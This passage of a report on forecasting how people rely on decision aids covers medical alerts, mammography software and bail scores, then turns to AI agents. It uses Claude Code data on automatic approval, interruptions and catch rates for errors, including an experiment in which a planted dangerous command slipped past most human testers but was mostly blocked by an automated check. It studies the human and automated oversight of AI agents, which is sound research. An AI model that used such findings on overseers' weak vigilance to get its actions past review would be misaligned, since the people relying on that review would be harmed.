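The same team's next program, ONCOCIN, suggests that their diagnosis was right. It advised on chemotherapy, and doctors used it in place of a paper form that they had to fill in anyway. Each use took five to seven minutes, and half an hour's training was enough. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use in May 1981. Asking doctors what they wanted would have been a poorer guide to what they would use. In the team's survey, doctors rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice-giving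 program, and MYCIN already had that ability.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software checks each order a doctor enters and warns about allergies, dangerous combinations and unusual doses. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites evidence linking such systems to reductions of up to 81% in medication errors. Tens of billions of dollars in US federal stimulus money helped spread the electronic health records that issue the warnings.

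Doctors override most of the alerts they get from computerized order-entry systems. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The rate doesn't seem to have fallen in two decades. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists rates of 88%, 95% and 58% from early studies and 91%, 94% and 96% from recent ones. At the hospital it examined, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions.

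Many of the warnings are useless, so overriding them is not necessarily underreliance. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They found that only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers considered 340 of those overrides justified. The other 15 were relevant warnings that the doctors should have heeded. The doctors heeded the remaining 13 relevant warnings, or 46% of the 28.

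For a forecaster, the 46% is much more informative than the 93% override rate, but it is rough. Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers' agreement about which responses were appropriate was only fair. The hospital's log would have been even more misleading, because it recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, and in at least 155 of those cases the records showed that the doctor had placed the same order again within 48 hours.

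Researchers have two main explanations for why doctors stop responding to alerts, and they lead to different forecasts. If doctors become used to an alert, their response rate should start high and decline over the months. If they are overloaded, it should depend on how many alerts they get. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Responses to six newly introduced reminders, such as those for vaccinations and screening, showed no pattern of decline. But the share of reminders that clinicians accepted was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

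If the extra reminders cause the drop, adding more soon reduces the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit. With six, it falls to about 7%, or 0.4 per visit. This calculation assumes that giving one clinician more reminders would lower acceptance as much as the differences between clinicians suggest, which the records can't confirm. The records also don't rule out habituation in other settings. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

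Whether people heed an alert also depends on when it appears. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, a problem that a more accurate model wouldn't fix.

### Software that insurers paid for

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. After promising results on sets of test images, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, began paying more for its use. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and the country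 was spending more than $400 million a year on it.

The early results were poor. At seven facilities that introduced the software between 1998 and 2002, the share of screened women called back rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, or about 31 more per thousand, while the number of cancers found per thousand hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after). A larger analysis summarised by NEJM Clinician, covering 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, found a smaller rise in callbacks, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in the share of cancers detected.

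These results may understate the software's value, because many of the radiologists were still learning to use it, on film images that were going out of date. But radiologists did no better with it on the digital mammograms that followed. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result.

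Clinics clearly adopted this aid more widely than its benefits justified. It is less certain that radiologists also relied on it too heavily. The extra recalls suggest that they followed false marks. There is also weak evidence that they made the opposite error and relaxed when the software marked nothing. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be close to zero.

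An aid's value also depends on what it replaces. Some screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women in which one reader using the software found nearly the same number of cancers as two readers. The software might therefore be useful to a programme short of radiologists, even though it didn't help American radiologists who were already reading alone.

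### Scores that judges and managers could overrule

Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Reformers hoped the scores would lead judges to jail fewer low-risk people and treat similar cases alike. Kentucky judges already saw the scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change. In cases near the cut-off, the recommendation led judges to waive money bail about 50% more often, although it gave them no new information about the defendants' risk.

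Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can share the blame with the legislature that made the recommendation, but only if the judge followed it. Albright inferred this from the judges' decisions, not their own accounts. Still, the result is hard to explain if scores affect judges only by giving them information.

Albright's data end in 2013, and the effect didn't last. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that gain had gone by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. A forecast extrapolated from those first months would have put the 2016 effect at more than twice its actual size.

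The average also hides large differences between judges. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Kentucky and Virginia, found that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates overall, but that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the tools. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation, so the recommendation widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

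Managers have similar freedom when an employer introduces a hiring test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and it made new workers stay about 15% longer. Firms let managers overrule the test in case they noticed something it missed. But the more often managers overruled it, the worse their hires were on average, even when their applicants were similar.

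The comparison is between managers rather than single decisions, so some exceptions may still have been wise. But the managers would probably have done better with fewer exceptions, whereas most of the doctors' overrides in Seoul were correct.

### What separates ignored aids from overused ones

Payment explains much of the difference in adoption. Using MYCIN would have taken doctors' own time, while insurers and the federal government paid for mammography software and helped pay for the systems behind drug alerts. But payment doesn't explain how people responded to the aids once they had them. Doctors dismissed the drug alerts, while radiologists apparently acted on many of the areas that mammography software marked.

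False alarms partly explain the dismissed alerts, and Ancker and colleagues' results support this, but they can't be the whole explanation. At the seven facilities that introduced mammography software, only 3.2% of the women called back had cancer, a lower share than the 7.3% of Seoul alerts that were relevant. Radiologists tolerated so many false alarms because a missed cancer can be fatal, while an unnecessary recall usually isn't.

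They may also have been protecting themselves. A radiologist who ignores a mark on what proves to be a cancer will struggle to justify that decision, while the patient bears most of the burden of an unnecessary recall. A doctor who overrides an irrelevant drug warning risks very little. Together with the Kentucky results, this suggests that people follow an aid when doing so protects them from blame and ignore it otherwise. But only the Kentucky study tested the idea directly, and the effect it found faded, perhaps because the protection was weaker than judges had hoped.

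The default, or what happens if the user does nothing, also matters. MYCIN gave no advice unless a doctor went looking for it. In Seoul, the order went through unless the doctor changed it. Six of the seven mammography facilities ran the software on every screening mammogram, so radiologists didn't decide each time whether to use it. Half a dozen cases are too few to show how much each of the four possible explanations matters, but they do give forecasters reason not to assume that people will follow the more accurate aid.

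### The growth curve and its missing ceiling

A forecast of adoption needs a path over time as well as a final level. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining potential users run out. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the aid by time t, and K is the ceiling that adoption approaches. The parameter b is the growth rate, and t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of K.

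Well before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to roughly K × exp(b(t − t0)), which is ordinary exponential growth. A high ceiling with a late midpoint then produces nearly the same numbers as a low ceiling with an early midpoint, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from early data.

Suppose 2% of a hospital group's doctors use a new aid in year 0 and 4% in year 1. Rearranging the formula gives b(t − t0) = ln(A / (K − A)), so a forecaster who assumes a ceiling can calculate the growth rate and midpoint from these readings. A ceiling of 30% fits both readings exactly, with a growth rate of 0.77 and a midpoint at 3.4 years. A ceiling of 90% also fits them exactly, with a growth rate of 0.72 and a midpoint at 5.3 years.

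| Year | Adoption if K = 30% | Adoption if K = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 25.7% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 56.3% |

In year 2 the curves are less than half a percentage point apart, a gap few surveys could detect. By year 6, one forecast is more than twice the other. Small errors in the early readings have a similarly large effect on the forecast. Even if the forecaster knew the ceiling was 90%, a reading of 3.5% in year 1 instead of 4% would lower the forecast for year 6 from 56% to 38%.

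The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from other evidence. A forecaster can count the people whose job, equipment and employer's rules would allow them to use the aid, and then check what share of such people adopted similar aids in the past. Even a good estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. Nobody could have predicted Medicare's 2002 payment change from the adoption figures for 1998 to 2001. The curve also never falls, so it can't describe behaviour like that of the Kentucky judges, who changed their decisions and then partly returned to their earlier pattern.

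### Choosing a reference class

It is usually better to choose past aids that resemble the new system in payment, blame, false alarms and defaults than aids from the same profession. Drug alerts and mammography software, for example, are both medical but suggest opposite forecasts. It is also usually better to choose separately for each term in the formula for errors that get through, because the best precedent for how many people will use a system may be a poor one for how well they will check it.

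Drug alerts are a reasonable reference class for the catch rate when an AI agent asks its user for permission before each risky action, because in both cases software repeatedly interrupts a busy person, usually for no good reason. The Seoul doctors acted on 13 of 28 relevant warnings, which gives a starting estimate of 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 64%.

The forecaster then has to adjust this figure. Seoul's alerts were ones that doctors often overrode, so the estimate may be too low for a system with better warnings. It may be too high because the doctor had written the order and could draw on knowledge of the patient, whereas the agent's user may never have looked at the files that the agent wants to change. For both people the easy response is to carry on, but the doctor does so by rejecting the software's advice and the user by accepting the agent's proposal.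 The same habit would therefore count as underreliance in the hospital and overreliance with the agent.

Sometimes two reference classes both look plausible. A new program that suggests diagnoses might never enter routine use, like MYCIN, or it might spread as widely as mammography software, which was used on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms six years after the payment change. Averaging the two rates gives 37%, which matches neither outcome. A more useful forecast would identify what determines the outcome, such as whether insurers will pay and whether doctors will have to type anything, and then give a probability for each of the two outcomes.

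Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people write more about spectacular failures than about software that works. In early randomised trials of computer advice for doctors, 33 of 45 aids for treatment or prevention clearly improved practice, but only one of five diagnostic aids did. Someone who knew only about MYCIN and mammography would be too pessimistic about reminders to give a vaccine. Trials are biased too, because participants know they are being watched and the trial may end before the novelty wears off.

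A more serious difficulty is that most of these older aids advised on one narrow decision. A doctor couldn't ask MYCIN to write a referral letter, so its builders knew which task it would do if anyone used it. People with a general-purpose AI system choose the tasks themselves, and Bick and colleagues' survey suggests they choose more tasks as they gain experience. Older aids can provide a starting estimate of u for a particular task, but they are very little help in estimating h, the share of work that people hand over completely.

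Narrow aids also left most of the work to the person. The radiologist still read the scan and the judge still heard the case, so each had some basis for disagreeing with the aid. Someone who asks an AI system for a finished contract may have no view of their own to compare it with. Collision alerts in aircraft and laboratory studies of automation bias provide better evidence on some of these points, but they too mostly involve one decision at a time.

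Earlier decision aids changed slowly. Within about five years of the end of active work on MYCIN, new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date, whereas a supplier can now replace the model behind a product several times a year. If a new version produces far fewer false alarms, drug alerts may stop being a suitable reference class partway through the forecast period.

For work like the contract, a forecaster can break the job into smaller decisions that do have precedents. Responses to drug alerts give some idea of how often a lawyer will act on a clause the system flags as risky. For mistakes in clauses it doesn't flag, the closest precedent is probably radiologists who may have missed cancers that their software didn't mark, but that evidence is weak.

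## What people hand over to AI at work

Evidence from older decision aids is little help in estimating how much work people will hand over to a general-purpose AI system, so forecasters need evidence from people who use one now. National surveys measure how many workers and firms use AI. There is less evidence on delegation, and most of it comes from one supplier's records of programmers at work.

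### Counting firms and counting workers

About a quarter of American firms use AI, compared with at least two-fifths of workers. The share of firms rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 35.1% to 45.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

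Most of the gap probably comes from firm size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and finds that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. A survey of firms counts a corner shop and a bank equally, but a survey of workers includes far more people from the bank.

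A count of firms can also exaggerate use, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one person there uses AI. Suppose one firm employs 910 people and nine others employ ten each. At the large firm, 40% of the staff use AI, while one person does at one of the small firms and nobody does at the other eight. Then 20% of firms use AI, 92% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 36.5% of workers use it themselves.

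Unsanctioned use has the opposite effect, since employees may use AI without their employer knowing. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap, because executives already report high rates of adoption, but it may explain some. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that around the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Those 23% employed 41% of the workforce. At about the same time, 41% of workers told a separate survey that they used generative AI for their jobs. Both 41% figures could be right only if everyone at those firms used AI. The surveys cover slightly different workers, but whoever answers for a firm probably overlooks some use or considers it too minor to mention.

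Reported AI use also depends on how the survey words the question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159%, according to Allen. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Willison. The second change had little visible effect, with 24.2% of firms reporting use in the first survey after it and 25.0% in the next. Forecasts of the 2026 figure made in early 2025 were therefore based on a question the Bureau no longer asks.

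Payment records give a much higher figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. However, Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) points out that the data cover only customers of the payments company Ramp. The data also miss free tools and include subscriptions that staff rarely use.

Most of this use is light. In a Gallup poll from early 2026, half of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% a few times a week and 13% every day, according to WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Use also varies widely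 by occupation. Among American managers, it rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. A forecaster estimating *u* for managers' software would therefore start far too low by using the average for all workers.

None of these figures measures *h*, the share of AI-assisted tasks that people hand over completely. The closest is in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, where 66% of the firms using AI said that it helped people with tasks but did not replace them in any. Even this figure could miss many complete handovers, because a manager who signs a report that AI wrote from start to finish may still say that AI only helped.

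### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic has better records of delegation because it runs Claude Code, an agent that edits files, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

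Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The rise in automatic approval could mean that people take less care as they get used to the agent. Anthropic thinks instead that new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users would catch a very different share of the agent's mistakes under each explanation.

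Like an approval rate, an interruption rate counts good and bad turns together, so it doesn't show how well the user catches the bad ones. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 turns are going wrong and the user interrupts 90 turns. A user who is watching closely might catch 45 of the bad turns, a catch rate of 90%, while one who interrupts at random would catch about four or five.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than errors. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections rise only from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. Experienced users may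 also take on harder work, which would require more interruptions even if they watched the agent no more closely. And people who dislike the agent presumably give up long before their 750th session, so new and experienced users differ in more than experience.

Anthropic could test these explanations by randomly assigning experienced users to manual or automatic approval, planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many each group stopped. If watching the agent is a good substitute for approving each step, both groups should stop a similar share of the errors. Following the same users from their first weeks, with tasks of equal difficulty, would show whether they become less careful. Without an experiment, Anthropic could check whether users interrupt more often on turns that were going wrong, and how often they later undo work they had let through.

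When the user notices an error also matters. A programmer who finds a bad edit an hour later can usually reverse it, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface, which other companies use to build products on Claude, were irreversible. For those actions, only errors caught beforehand count towards the catch rate.

The same data suggest that people oversee AI less on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

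### A trend in the longest runs

The longest turns grew quickly during the study. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, at least one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced a jump at each release. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements therefore probably contributed. If so, delegation could keep rising without any new model.

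The argument is plausible, but the smoothness of the trend is weak evidence for it because users may switch to a new model gradually. The trend also didn't last. If it had continued, the figure would have been more than 55 minutes by mid-February, but it was about 42. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the number of users doubling and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A forecast of delegation can therefore fail because new people start using the system, even if nobody changes their habits.

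### Who decides what

How long people let an agent run alone doesn't show which decisions they leave to it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

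A single value of *h* can't describe this division of labour. A programmer who specifies a payment system in detail and leaves all the code to Claude has handed over the execution but kept most of the planning. This split suggests to forecasters which errors people are well placed to catch. People can compare the result with their own plan, but a flaw in one of several hundred lines of code involves choices they may never have considered.

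People with more expertise in a task delegated more work per instruction. In a typical novice session, each prompt set off about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 in an expert session, or about 140% more. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work. When the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, which compounds to about 41% more for experts than for novices.

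Sessions also went better for users with more expertise. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, against 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Verified success required evidence such as a passing test, a saved change to the code or the user's confirmation. A session with an error that neither the tests nor the user caught would count as a success, so these rates are little evidence of how often users catch errors. The classifier also rated expertise partly by how often users corrected Claude and what they asked it to verify, and users may look more expert when a session is going well.

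The work itself changed during those seven months. Repairs to broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while data analysis and writing together doubled to about 20%. An error rate that a developer measured on October's tasks might have been wrong for April's, even with the same model.

### Finished work that nobody understood

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company and asked them to think aloud, so they could see much more of what people checked. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each used the same AI agent and had 30 minutes to build a prototype that would predict which employees would leave a company.

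The data deliberately omitted any record of who had left. The instructions mentioned this gap, and participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent tended to create one from certain variables and then "predict" it from the same variables, so its accuracy of over 90% was meaningless. The table groups participants by how they began.

| First approach | Participants | Average completeness | Average validity |
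|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the problem | 5 | 18% | 65% |

Participants who kept more of the decisions finished less (a correlation of −0.59) but understood their own work better (+0.73). According to the paper's abstract, those who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results support this only weakly. Only 17 participants had validity scores, and the difference in scores between those with high and low understanding (62% against 51%) could easily be due to chance.

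The finding about unnoticed errors is more useful to a forecaster. Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models contained the circular prediction. None of those 11 people noticed, although four counted as experts. Even if the other four participants all avoided the error through vigilance, the catch rate was only 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 52%. This rate covers one kind of error under time pressure, so it is a poor estimate for office work in general. But a forecaster who assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors would need a good explanation of why they would do so much better than these participants.

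Reading the output was not enough to catch its errors. One designer kept reading despite admitting they could not pick out problems, and produced work with a validity score of 38%. In a separate exercise without AI, participants looked for flaws in a finished analysis. More than half caught most of the errors that were plain from the text, but nobody noticed that a written interpretation left out the near-zero results beside it. In the formula for the catch rate, these misses count as failures to notice errors, since all of these people reviewed the work.

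People's descriptions of their own delegation were also a poor guide to their behavior. Before the task, participants rated on a five-point scale how involved they usually were when working with AI, and the researchers later rated how involved they were in the task. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. One designer who claimed to lead the work sent only two prompts. The self-ratings referred to participants' usual jobs, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, a forecaster who relied on such a survey would probably overestimate how much checking is done by the people least able to do it.

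Experts in this study tended to delegate less, while experts in the coding sessions got more work out of each prompt. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Someone can give a precise instruction that sets off a dozen actions and still make the important decisions. The task in this study was also unfamiliar. One expert said that in everyday work they now just looked at summaries, but that they would start more manually with a new dataset. A pilot with unfamiliar tasks may therefore make experts look more careful than they will be once the work is routine.

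### How successes and failures change delegation

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how fast people change what they delegate as they see results. Its 240 participants did ten rounds of each of three tasks with what they were told was one AI assistant. The researchers had fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

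The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

Change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far. The term n₀ measures how firmly the person held the initial belief, as a number of imaginary past outcomes. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. The AI then gets three of its next ten answers right. Under Bayes' rule, the person's new estimate is (7 + 3) ÷ 20, or 50%.

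Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. In the example, that would leave the person at 60%, twice the AI's real accuracy on the task. People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next.

A system's performance on one task is some evidence about its general quality, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in calling this carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. The effect on delegation was also modest. When the researchers considered belief and self-confidence together, ten points more belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Three points of carried-over belief would therefore raise the odds by only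 about 6%.

Unlike most workers, participants saw the correct answer every time. At work, an error that nobody notices looks like a success. If an AI system is right 70% of the time and its user notices only a third of its mistakes, it will appear to be right 90% of the time. The user's belief will drift towards 90%, and they will delegate more. The 11 people with circular models had just had an experience of this kind. When users notice few of the errors, they can therefore end up delegating more as well as letting more errors through.

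### From programmers to other work

Software accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's public interface in early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Evidence from elsewhere mostly concerns time saved or the quality of the result. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. *Work Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cites an experiment on product innovation in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. Neither result shows how much people left to the AI or how carefully they checked its work.

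Some of the coding sessions were by people outside software. When these sessions produced code, they reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software. But a lawyer who has Claude write a program to find missing clauses can test it by running it on a contract, which isn't possible with a legal argument. Anthropic similarly says that checking an agent's output in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort, and suggests that trust may grow more slowly there.

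People who are slower to trust AI would not necessarily let fewer errors through. Suppose lawyers hand over half as large a share of their AI-assisted tasks as programmers do, but catch 30% of the errors where programmers catch 70%. If the AI's error rate is the same for both, lawyers would let through about 17% more errors per AI-assisted task, because they delegate half as much but miss 70% of errors instead of 30%.

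Suppliers' chat logs also leave out people who don't use AI, and they concentrate on a few kinds of work. According to Bick and colleagues, the ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in suppliers' data but only 22% in their survey of workers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people read its results. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may be right, but the interruption rates don't prove it, and outsiders can't examine the sessions behind them.

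The direction of these findings probably carries over better than the numbers. It is reasonable to expect accountants or lawyers to approve more automatically as they gain experience, but not that 40% of their sessions will run that way or that interruptions will make up for the lost checks. Those figures have to come from a trial in the new setting, and a short trial won't be enough. A user who runs five sessions a day needs 150 working days, or about seven months, to reach the 750 sessions at which Anthropic measured its experienced users.

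## How often people accept wrong or arbitrary AI output

In experiments, people have caught from about 5% to about 80% of an automated system's errors. The experiments differed in the errors, the people, and how much other work those people had to do, so a forecaster needs to know how an experiment worked before using its catch rate.

### Flight simulators in the 1990s

The idea that people stop checking a machine they are used to comes largely from research on aircraft cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 volunteers fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

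After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were noticing far fewer of the system's failures. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives detection rates of 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. When volunteers had nothing to do but monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was, so the 33% rate probably arose because they were attending to their other tasks.

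In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 student volunteers flew a simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, the students who had it responded only about six times in ten, while those without it responded to nearly all of the same events. When its recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it more often than not.

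Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But *Automation*, a report on a comparison of this kind, found that the aid modestly improved performance on all the other events. An aid that rarely fails can reduce total mistakes even if people miss many of its failures. Whether people would be better off without the aid therefore depends on how many errors they would make alone, as well as how many of its failures they catch.

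Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Alberdi et al. (2009) give one reason training might fail. They argue that "over-reliance" suggests a single fault in the user, when several mechanisms can make people miss what an alerting system has not flagged. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may reasonably treat the lack of a computer mark as evidence that it is harmless. Telling this radiologist to be less trusting would not help much, because the software usually does mark cancers.

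These experiments explain why people miss errors better than they predict how many errors people will miss in AI-generated work. In the simulators, people could spot the mistake by glancing at an instrument. A person reviewing a contract or a computer program has to work out the right answer, so the simulator rates are probably too high for that kind of work.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

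In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

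These figures are catch rates. The most experienced group's rate is close to the 44% for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, but the other two groups did much worse. One possible reason is that the dermatologists had to rate each image before seeing any advice, while these radiologists saw the suggestion from the start.

The comparison between right and wrong suggestions may slightly exaggerate the harm, because the two sets of suggestions came with different mammograms, some of which may have been harder to grade. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from real software.

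### A dangerous command among routine requests

Programmers who use Claude Code without automatic approval often have to approve or reject commands before the agent runs them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, but the contrast with plans is some evidence for it, because it shows that users do reject some things. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

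Anthropic's experiment with a planted error is much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

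The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%). An automated check that reviews each command in place of the user blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

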